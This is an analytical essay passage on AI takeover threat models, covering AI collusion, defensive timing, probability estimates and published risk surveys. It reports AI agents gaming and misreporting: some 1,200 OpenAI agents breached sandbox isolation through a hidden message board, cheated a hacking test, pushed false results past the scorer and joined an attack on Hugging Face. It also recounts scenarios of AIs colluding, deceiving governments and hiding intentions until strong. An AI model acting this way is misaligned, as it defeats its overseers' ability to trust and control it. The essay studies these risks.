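The first pause did not solve the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training.) It could do this because it still controlled the computers those models ran on. If a misaligned AI had already copied itself to machines elsewhere, a pause at the company would not stop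 the copies, and someone would have to find them before shutting them down.

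## Would other AI systems defend people, stay out or join in?

If a misaligned AI had copied itself to machines around the world, people might need another AI system to find the copies. Vitalik Buterin made a broader argument of this kind in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He thinks stories of AI takeover describe one system becoming enormously powerful but leave out how everyone else's technology would also improve.

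He was responding to AI 2027, the fictional forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote. In one of its two endings, Agent-5, a misaligned AI belonging to an invented American company, OpenBrain, wins people's trust. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two or three months behind and has a misaligned AI of its own. In 2028 the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against people. Each tells its country's leaders that the other country is preparing terrible new weapons. Both governments then let AI run huge industrial zones, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year.

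In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both nations, but it serves the goals of the two old AIs. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have quietly infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. The plan is close to Yudkowsky's, except that the weapons are germs instead of nanomachines.

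Buterin objects that human defences hardly change in the forecast, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He estimates that cleaner air would divide the spread of an airborne disease by 4, immediate testing by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these divide it by 18, and he gives a range of about 10 to 20. His claim that these measures would stop even measles holds only in the upper part of that range. If one person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, dividing by 18 leaves 0.83 and the outbreak dies out, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.5 and measles keeps spreading.

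These defenses would also do less against replicators than against germs. A filter catches particles whatever they are made of, but it would not stop machines from multiplying outdoors on sunlight, which they could do without spreading from person to person. Equipment that detects new genetic sequences would miss a machine without genes. Buterin acknowledges that his arguments about disease do not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either could give an AI a sudden and complete victory.

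He does not claim that people would come through such a war unharmed. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. This requires that the attacker does not control everyone's physical security, cannot hack all the defences at once, and has not persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves.

### Who would build the defences?

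Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly superintelligence working with a rival company could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he did not expect such a superintelligence to exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies and their AIs buy up their competitors, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business. In AI 2027, the second-strongest AI joins the attacker.

He thought even a friendly rival would probably lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI might find an attack the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to delay a company by more than three months.

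He also distinguished between surviving a first strike and winning a war. Even if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. This is a fair objection to relying on Buterin's filters and lamps as a complete defence, but it applies only if the attacker already has an army. An AI working in secret with a few laboratories would not have one.

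Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought Buterin had overlooked where the defences would come from. By 2030 AI would be designing nearly all new technology, and in AI 2027 the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a filter or test would block their plan, they could choose not to invent it or design a poor one. Demski doubted that having more companies would solve the problem, because hundreds of them might still train their systems with similar methods on similar data. He also thought a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better attack than any people could describe and prepare for.

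Yudkowsky had not read Buterin's essay, but he objected to the general hope that AI for defence will stay ahead of AI for attack. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of their delusions. His example shows that companies can release a product before anyone has prepared for the harm it does. It is weaker evidence about threats that governments already fear, such as those DNA screening is meant to prevent, though the gaps in that screening are also what Yudkowsky would expect.

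### Six months against several years

Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month delay "seems fine". Both a takeover and a broad programme of defences would need years of physical construction, so a defender who started half a year late could still finish in time.

Whether that works depends on how long each side has to build. Keep *L* for the lead time and *T* for the time the attacker needs, and let *B* be the time a rival needs to build and deploy a defence. If the rival can start only once its own AI has caught up, the defence arrives in time when

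*L* + *B* < *T*

If the lead is six months and deployment takes 24 months, the defence is ready after 30 months. That is too late for an attack that takes 12 months to develop but early enough for one that takes 48.

| Lead time | Deployment time | Defence ready after | Against a 12-month project | Against a 48-month project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | 18 months late | 18 months early |
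| 1 month | 24 months | 25 months | 13 months late | 23 months early |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months early | 39 months early |

Cutting the lead from six months to one changes neither outcome, but cutting deployment time to three months saves people from the faster attack. On Davidson's assumptions, then, how quickly anyone can install protective equipment matters more than who is ahead.

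The rule also qualifies the no-intervention assumption. If *T* lies between *L* and *L* + *B* (6 to 30 months in the first row), a capable rival exists but still cannot protect everyone. The rival could warn people or help them find the attacker's laboratories, which would take much less time than fitting filters in every building.

Under the rule, the dates in AI 2027 favour the defenders. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, about 31 months before the attack. A rival that was three months behind and needed 24 months for deployment would finish in month 27, so DeepCent's AI might have had time to help people if it had been on their side. However, Consensus-1 waits a long time because it wants to be sure of winning, and it would presumably have attacked sooner if it had seen defences being built.

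A rival may not have to catch up before it starts. Installing lamps and filters does not require a superintelligence, and people could begin before any AI was capable of the attack. If they started a 24-month programme 18 months early, they would finish in month 6, in time for even the 12-month project. Yudkowsky thinks people neglect this kind of preparation. In the fastest version of the nanotechnology scenario, where *T* is about three weeks, only equipment already installed would help.

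### When a small lead becomes a large one

A lead measured in months does not show how much more powerful the leader is. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If the growth rate itself rises, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. He said the worst case is a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology. Whoever made the discovery first could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else did.

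The arithmetic for steady growth is simple. If two rivals' resources double every *d* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader always has

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as much as the other. In AI 2027, a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year. A six-month lead then makes the leader's economy 2^0.5, or 1.4 times, as large as its rival's. That is an advantage, but not an overwhelming one. If nanofactories could double in number every week, the same lead would be worth 26 doublings, a factor of 67 million, unless some limit on growth intervened.

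Steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between the leader and a rival, but that ratio can be enormous when doubling is fast. Davidson's view fits a world where growth depends on robots and building sites, while Kokotajlo's fits one where the leader already has a working nanofactory. The leader would still be in Davidson's world during the long process of developing a nanofactory, and a rival has its best chance to catch up before that process ends.

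The same thing can happen to research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's systems are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, or almost nine years' worth in two months. The forecast can therefore treat a two-month gap as dangerous, though that conclusion depends on research speeding up about fiftyfold. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and he wants powerful AI to be more widely available to prevent that.

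### How far ahead is anyone now?

AI models now hold the lead in capabilities only briefly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its capabilities index for about a year after its release in 2023. No model has come close to that since. OpenAI's o1 lasted just over three months, and the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

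Models further from the frontier are also only months behind. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

If deployment takes 24 months, a defence would be ready in about 26 months with a lead of seven weeks, 28 with a lead of four months and 31 with a lead of seven months. In each case it would be too late for the 12-month project but in time for the 48-month one. Buterin would take some comfort from the open-weight figure, since it suggests that many people could soon run a nearly up-to-date AI. But a misaligned or malicious system could use the same open models, and users already strip safeguards out of them.

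The figures may misstate the lead an attacker would have. The index covers general capability, but a company might be months ahead in designing molecules and behind in everything else. Companies also use their newest systems privately before releasing them, so the gap between public models can differ from the gap between the companies' newest systems. A model may also lose the top position to a newer model from the same developer, without any rival having caught up.

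The short leads in 2026 also come from a period when people still did much of the work of AI research. In the AI 2027 scenario, the other American companies are about six months behind OpenBrain by July 2027, after OpenBrain's systems have begun to accelerate its research. Short leads in 2026 make it less believable that one company will start far ahead, but a gap could still open later. A rival seven weeks behind will help only if its AI is willing to defend people.

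### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Drexler is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about using some AIs to check others. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to imagining every very capable AI as a single mind with its own goals. He thinks developers could instead build many separate systems for particular tasks, including some that only answer questions. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he returned to that report's argument about what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. Collusion may be easy for a few similar systems that can talk freely, but it gets harder as their number grows and their knowledge and roles differ, especially if any one of them gains by exposing the rest.

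Suppose a developer asks 20 systems to check a design for a molecular machine, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a hidden danger. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the AI systems have all learned the same habits from the same training, they may all stay silent, and the chance that any of them speaks up could be as low as 10 per cent. Demski's worry about similar training methods and data is therefore a serious problem for Drexler's plan. One supporter of the plan thought it would need careful design and many systems. With only two, the supporter thought, collusion would become nearly certain as they approached superintelligence.

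Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people could get superintelligences to betray each other. He argues that if 20 of them would all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way, because they can predict each other's choices far better than people can. He does not think they would need similar goals. Drexler replied that this treats the systems as minds pursuing their own plans, which is the assumption he wants developers to avoid. He also thought that dismissing a promising approach requires something closer to a proof.

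Neither side has a formal proof, and Yudkowsky said he did not expect one. He accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with those systems to stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them to plan and build defences first, while people still control most of the world's factories and materials. Other systems would attack the plans to look for weaknesses. Under the timing rule, the defenders would start before *T* begins.

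Drexler thought some very powerful technologies could be developed and deployed quickly for this purpose. If he is right about nanotechnology, his plan is more plausible, but the same speed would help an attacker. Yudkowsky would rather build one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds, than a group of AIs trained to spy on each other and detect lies. Such a group would have to become good at reasoning about deception. He expected even his own approach to fail, but thought it gave better odds.

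### What the Hugging Face attack shows about isolated agents

In July 2026 many AI agents cooperated against their developer's wishes in an attack on Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

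OpenAI had given its agents a very hard hacking test and put each one in a separate sandbox meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their false results. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

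The agents also organised themselves into a sprawling hierarchy, with more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a new agent with more, which assigned jobs to the others.

This is evidence that separate sandboxes aren't enough to prevent collusion. It also supports Finnveden's view that AIs far smarter than people would probably find some way to communicate, since a superintelligence should find it easier than agents did in 2026.

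It is weaker evidence about whether rival superintelligences would unite against humanity. The agents all came from one company and were trying to pass the same test, so they had little reason to betray each other. Drexler's plan calls for systems with different jobs and a reward for exposing cheats, and OpenAI had not set up anything like that. The agents were also trying to improve a score rather than divide up the world.

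The proportion who joined also depends on whom you count. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board took part in the attack. But OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, only 3.5 per cent joined. The agents who weren't on the board may never have found it, so their absence does not show that they would have refused. The agents also left enough messages for investigators to reconstruct much of what they did. A group of superintelligences might leave no such record, or might stop anyone from looking for one in time.

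### Could people offer a better deal?

Finnveden expected that if there were several superintelligences, all misaligned, they would overthrow people and "divide the spoils". Davidson asked why they would deal only with each other, when people could make them an open offer backed by law and a single AI that sided with people could expose all the rest. An AI that is already lying and breaking laws to seize power has less to back its promises with. Davidson compared the misaligned AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win.

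An AI choosing between the two sides would compare what it expected from each. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover succeeds and *a* the share of resources the AI would then get. Let *s* be the share people offer and *c* the chance that they keep their promise. If *u* measures how much the AI values a given share, it does better by siding with people when

*c* · *u*(*s*) > *p* · *u*(*a*)

Suppose a takeover has an even chance of success and would give the AI half of all resources. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and fully trusts people to keep their word, they must offer it more than 25 per cent. If extra resources matter less to it the more it has, so that *u* is the square root of its share, 12.5 per cent is enough. But if it thinks people have only an even chance of keeping their word, they must offer half in either case.

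Davidson stressed that an AI with modest wants might settle for very little, and that a few people could make the offer without the whole world agreeing. Finnveden doubted that this would work for an AI that wanted as much as possible. He thought people would be unlikely to promise it a large part of all future resources, and that a few individuals could not give it legal rights that a later government couldn't take away. He put the chance that people would make such an offer below 50 per cent, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be better than people at making useful deals.

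Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they could not enforce it and the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. If they asked for tools to check its honesty, it would give them tools with hidden flaws. This is a serious problem for a deal with one AI that has already won, but less so while several AIs still need human allies, because each has a reason to point out flaws in what the others provide. Even then, as Finnveden worried, people might be unable to tell which accusations were true.

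The difficulty of molecular nanotechnology also affects *p*. An AI with a working replicator might put *p* close to 1 and have little interest in any offer. During a long development project, it would still depend on laboratories and allies, so *p* would be lower, and one of the other AIs might decide that siding with people was safer.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with a mixed outcome, in which two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. A misaligned AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The two AIs merge their operations so that neither can seize power alone. An American rival, Elara-3, is aligned and works with the US government, which gives it most of OpenBrain's computing power.

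The two misaligned AIs gain influence over weapons in several countries but estimate that a takeover has only a 10 per cent chance of success. They therefore offer to leave the Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, with the last quarter going to Elara-3 for the benefit of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. Enforcing the peace means shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing for the first few months, and it takes nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only the treaty-enforcing AI.

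The story shows how some AIs could join an attacker while another defended people, and how all of them might still prefer a bargain to a war. It also suggests that an aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and use the resources of people who trust it, while a misaligned one can exploit any field where attack is easier than defence and does not have to wait for permission. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic. The story also makes alignment slightly easier than in AI 2027 and the government somewhat more competent, so the shorter lead alone cannot explain the better ending.

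## How do these assumptions change estimates of the risk?

The misaligned AIs in that story think a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of success. People who try to estimate the real risk often break a scenario into steps, guess how likely each one is, and multiply. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence exists and tries Yudkowsky's plan. Its chance of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

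The first five numbers are the chances that the AI designs the first parts, gets someone to make them, uses them to build better machinery, spreads replicators around the world, and kills everyone with them. The sixth is the chance that nobody stops it. If all six numbers were 50 per cent, *P* would be 1 in 64, or less than 2 per cent.

### Why multiplying can mislead

The formula works only if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which is hard to judge. An AI that has already designed working molecular parts must be extremely good at chemistry, so it also has a better chance of building the next generation of machinery. Someone who guesses each number separately will therefore get a total that is too low.

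The error can be large. Suppose each of the first five steps looks like an even chance. Multiplying them gives 3 per cent. But suppose they look that way because of a single unknown, which is whether the AI can predict how molecules behave without testing them. If it can, each step has a 90 per cent chance of working, and if it can't, each has a 10 per cent chance. With even odds on the unknown, each step taken alone still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance that all five work is

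½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

The total is therefore 30 per cent instead of 3. titotal's estimate that the plan would almost certainly fail without experiments came from rating the steps one by one, so it is open to this objection.

The best-known estimate of this type covers AI takeover in general. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives rough probabilities for six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. In the last premise, an existential catastrophe means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not it kills everyone.

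| Premise, by 2070 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
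| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5 per cent. He knew that this method could bias the result. People may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the product. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith tried again with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

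He also pointed out that using fewer premises can mislead, since a single broad question can hide how many things have to go wrong. He treated his total as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith's total is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of his premises. Raising each of the first five by a fifth, for example from 65 to 78 per cent, increases the total from 5 to 13 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

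### How the length of the plan affects its chances

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the sixth number depends heavily on how long the other five steps take. Suppose people have the same chance of stopping the AI in every month that it works on the plan. If λ is the monthly rate and *T* is the length of the plan in months, the AI's chance of finishing is

*p*₆ = exp(−λ*T*)

At 5 per cent a month, this probability is about 99 per cent for a plan that takes a week, 30 per cent for one that takes two years and 0.2 per cent for one that takes ten years. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the table also gives results for a much lower and a much higher rate.

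| Length of the plan | 1% a month | 5% a month | 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| One year | 89% | 55% | 9% |
| Two years | 79% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Ten years | 30% | 0.2% | Less than 1 in 10 billion |

The longer the plan takes, the more Yudkowsky's argument depends on the assumption that no one intervenes. How watchful people are hardly matters if the plan takes a week, but it matters more than almost anything else if the plan takes ten years.

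Someone who is unsure how long the plan would take might give the one-week version a 10 per cent chance of being right and the ten-year version 90 per cent. At 5 per cent a month, the overall chance that the AI finishes in secret is then about 10 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the one-week version.

Kokotajlo's 50 per cent estimate for a million superintelligences depends heavily on a country helping them. If they instead had to hide for three years, with a 5 per cent chance of being stopped each month, the same calculation would give them a 17 per cent chance of not being stopped. That would cut the estimate to about 8 per cent, even if secrecy did not slow the research.

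A constant rate is a big simplification, because bigger projects attract more attention. Suppose instead that each team adds 0.5 per cent a month to the rate at which a project is stopped. One team working for ten years and ten teams working for one year each put in 120 team-months, so each project has a 55 per cent chance of finishing. An AI that saves time by hiring more people therefore doesn't necessarily become harder to stop. It gains more from needing fewer tests, because that reduces both the time and the number of people who see the work.

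The rate could also change over time. A long plan gives rival AIs a chance to catch up and install defences, which would raise the rate. But an AI that had gone unnoticed for two years might be very well hidden, which would lower it.

Uncertainty about the rate makes long plans look more dangerous than the average rate would suggest. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent a month. Using the average, 10.5 per cent, would give a two-year plan only an 8 per cent chance of success. The correct method is to average the chances of success at each rate, 79 per cent and 0.8 per cent, which gives 40 per cent. This is the shared-cause problem again, because every month depends on the same unknown, and a world that is inattentive stays so for the whole two years.

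### Does the argument need nanotechnology?

Even a very low probability for the nanotechnology plan would weaken the wider case for AI risk only slightly if an AI had other ways to take over. *For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who works on materials, urged people worried about AI to drop the subject of nanotechnology for this reason. The writer doubted that only a lack of intelligence stops people from making a nanoassembler out of a few bottles of mail-order chemicals.

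The post also pointed out that a future with both superhuman AI and molecular nanotechnology can't be more likely than one with superhuman AI, though the extra detail may make the story more convincing. The writer thought an AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and planning better than its opponents, and worried that physicists would stop listening if they heard about nanobots first.

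One reader replied that nanotechnology had only ever been one example among a dozen, so the chance that at least one would work was "pretty high". If twelve routes each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

But the routes are not independent. Suppose all twelve require the AI to stay unnoticed for a year, it has a 10 per cent chance of doing that, and any route would then succeed. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is also only 10 per cent. Shared causes therefore make it less likely that at least one route works than it would be if the routes were independent. They also make a chain of steps more likely to succeed than simple multiplication suggests.

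The strongest argument for takeover without nanotechnology doesn't require superintelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely. Training such a system would take far more computing than running a copy. From another researcher's estimates of both, Karnofsky calculates that the developer could use its training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's workforce.

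These AIs could earn money and use it to run more copies. They could persuade or blackmail people into renting servers and buying property for them, giving them places authorities could not easily shut down. From there they might build robots, develop biological weapons or break into other people's computers. Karnofsky expects companies to do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy, because it is profitable. The AIs could mostly behave themselves until they were strong enough to win, as potential rebels often do before a revolution.

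This plan can take years, so it does not rely on Yudkowsky's assumption about speed, but it relies even more on his other assumption. Karnofsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", including most of those that people are trying to use for help. He accepts that a balance of power between companies and governments is a reasonable reply to many stories about AI, but says it fails if the AIs would rather work with each other than with people. That is true, but Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AIs would prefer this. Karnofsky shows that a united population of AIs would be extremely dangerous, and leaves whether AIs would unite for later essays.

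Other people have proposed faster routes. In an online debate, one participant thought a superintelligence could steal a great deal of money and break into nearly every computer system within days or weeks. It could then hire, trick or threaten people to get them to release new diseases and stop anyone from building a rival. Another participant agreed that an AI might eventually win without nanotechnology, but thought the extra time it needed to replace human industry would make safeguards much more effective. Their disagreement, like the one about nanotechnology, was about how much time people would have to respond.

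Some routes to catastrophe also have no single attacker to stop. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI might lead to everyone's death by who intends it: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI. In the example where nobody intends it, robots gradually become the world's main producers and consumers, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. In another, countries program their drones to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and small clashes grow into a world war.

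In these stories, having more actors contributes to the danger because each country or company responds to what the others do. The no-intervention assumption therefore matters most for plans that an AI carries out in secret or that other AIs could expose, and less for public disasters that nobody is able or willing to stop.

### Is the claim testable?

Critics object that, with all these alternatives available, no experiment could count against the claim that a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. If someone shows that diamondoid replicators won't work, a defender can move on to engineered diseases, then to hacking, and finally to something no human has thought of.

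The best-known recent version of this complaint is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize. They wrote that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligences will do, and nothing testable about earlier systems. They were mainly attacking the book's claims about what AIs will want, but the complaint also applies to its claims about what AIs could build.

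A reader replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until the systems are very capable. This is fair, since people can have good reason to think a bridge will collapse under a certain weight without testing it. But engineers trust such calculations because the same theory has correctly predicted the behaviour of many other bridges, and there is no similar record for superintelligence.

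In an older online debate, one participant objected that if ruling out many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe never lowers the estimated risk, people who think AI is dangerous can dismiss any evidence against their view. His opponent asked him to imagine that Drexler had died before thinking of molecular nanotechnology. People who then studied only cyberwar might have decided that AI was no great threat, and they would have been wrong to ignore weapons they had not imagined. But the opponent accepted that if nobody could find a single example of greater intelligence giving a decisive advantage, that would be a reason to doubt the general claim.

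I think, as his concession suggests, that a failed example should lower the estimate by an amount that depends on why it failed.

If diamond machinery fails because of some peculiarity of diamond surfaces, engineered diseases are just as dangerous as before. But if it fails because even a superintelligence needs years of experiments to build anything new, most other new weapons would take longer too. Defenders of the nanotechnology scenario could make their claim easier to test by saying in advance how many design-build-test cycles they expect a very capable AI to need for a new molecular machine, and how far they would lower their estimates of the risk if it needed many more.

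### Which assumption matters more?

Let *a* be the chance that the nanotechnology route succeeds and *b* the chance that some other route does. If the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* (the nanotechnology route) is 10 per cent and *b* (the other routes) is 30 per cent. The total is 37 per cent. If new evidence cuts the nanotechnology route to 1 per cent, the total falls only to about 31 per cent. If the same evidence also shows that experiments slow down everything an AI might build, and so cuts the other routes to 20 per cent, the total falls to about 21 per cent.

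Now suppose the original figures were based on the assumption that nobody would intervene, but people or other AIs would in fact stop half of all attempts.

| Assumption | Nanotechnology | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Nobody intervenes, and nanotechnology is much harder | 1% | 30% | 31% |
| Others stop half of all attempts | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| Others stop half of the other attempts, but nanotechnology is too fast to stop | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |
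| Others stop half of all attempts, and nanotechnology is much harder | 0.5% | 15% | 15% |

On these figures, dropping the no-intervention assumption lowers the total three times as much as nearly eliminating the nanotechnology route, because it affects every route. A defender able to block any route would lower the total from 37 to 31 per cent with only about a one in six chance of success. The result would be different if nanotechnology were by far the most likely route, or if the other routes had no attacker to stop.

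Intervention also affects how many attempts an AI gets. In a related debate, one participant noted that a defence which works 93 per cent of the time is useless against an attacker who can keep trying, but valuable if a failed attack has serious consequences for the attacker. An AI that could make ten attempts would have about a 52 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If it were shut down after its first failure, its chance would be 7 per cent.

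The total of 37 per cent assumes that an AI that fails with one route can still try the other. If it gets only one attempt and knows which route is better, it will choose the one with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. The total is then 30 per cent, and cutting nanotechnology's chance of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would not change it.

Barnett and colleagues are hopeful about intervention for a related reason. They expect people to notice and correct problems while AIs are too powerful for just anyone to switch off but too weak to defeat the world. They argue that this range is wide, and compare AIs in it to Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which could not conquer humanity. They are answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that people get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because any mistake is fatal once it is strong enough to kill everyone.

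OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack partly supports them, though another agent got around its restrictions weeks after training resumed. A period of warning helps only if people find lasting solutions during it and the AI does not hide its intentions until the period is over.

### What published estimates include

Sixteen years after Drexler's *Nanosystems*, specialists in catastrophic risk still took nanotechnology as seriously as AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers were as follows.

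| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people, but no more likely to kill everyone. The AI figures are the same for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that many participants expected a very large AI disaster to leave no survivors. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophic risks probably worry about them more than most. A disaster in which an AI used nanotechnology might belong in both rows, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

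Later estimates put the risk from AI well above other human-made risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gave unaligned AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. He gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks 1 in 30 each, and other human-made risks 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. None of these figures is for nanotechnology alone. The 2 per cent covers a whole group of dangers, whereas the people surveyed in 2008 gave nanotechnology weapons alone a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, which is a narrower category than existential catastrophe.

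Ord's estimate of 10 per cent takes into account the serious efforts people will probably make to reduce the risk. McAleese thinks the risk would be far higher without those efforts, and guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. He also assumes that once the first aligned superintelligence exists, a later misaligned one would probably do little harm. In that case, Yudkowsky's first-mover effect would protect people.

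*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) has the most explicit treatment of other actors, but it gives no probabilities. It contains a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show how separate failures could combine to cause an accident. In this one, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence is possible, someone builds an AI that can improve itself, containment fails, attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Barrett and Baum thought the probabilities were too uncertain to estimate without a lot more research.

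In Barrett and Baum's model, containment includes "AI enforcement", in which some AIs prevent others from gaining overwhelming power. The model does not include interventions by the rest of society, such as a supplier refusing an order or police raiding a laboratory. Barrett and Baum also define a "hard takeoff" as a rise in AI ability so rapid that people have no opportunity to intervene. Anyone who uses that definition has to estimate how likely a hard takeoff is without assuming that a fast rise leaves no time to respond.

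A fault tree also has to show whether one failure is enough or several must happen together. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence restates this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* people failing to contain it. If each failure had an independent 50 per cent chance, containment would fail 75 per cent of the time under the first version and 25 per cent under the second, a difference as large as many disagreements about the probabilities themselves. The second version makes more sense, because an AI that grows but stays contained has not escaped.

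Researchers have recently started to give more attention to other actors. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) observes that people commonly think of AI risk as coming from one independent system, and separates this case from those where several systems interact. That distinction would help with nanotechnology too, because an estimate for one AI acting alone doesn't necessarily apply to a world with many.

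| Estimate | Role of nanotechnology | Assumption about other actors |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 5% for nanotechnology weapons and 5% for AI | Separate category | None stated |
| Ord, reported by McAleese: 10% for AI | No separate figure | People make serious efforts to reduce the risk |
| Barrett and Baum: no figure | Not a required step | Other AIs may contain the attacker; most of society is left out |
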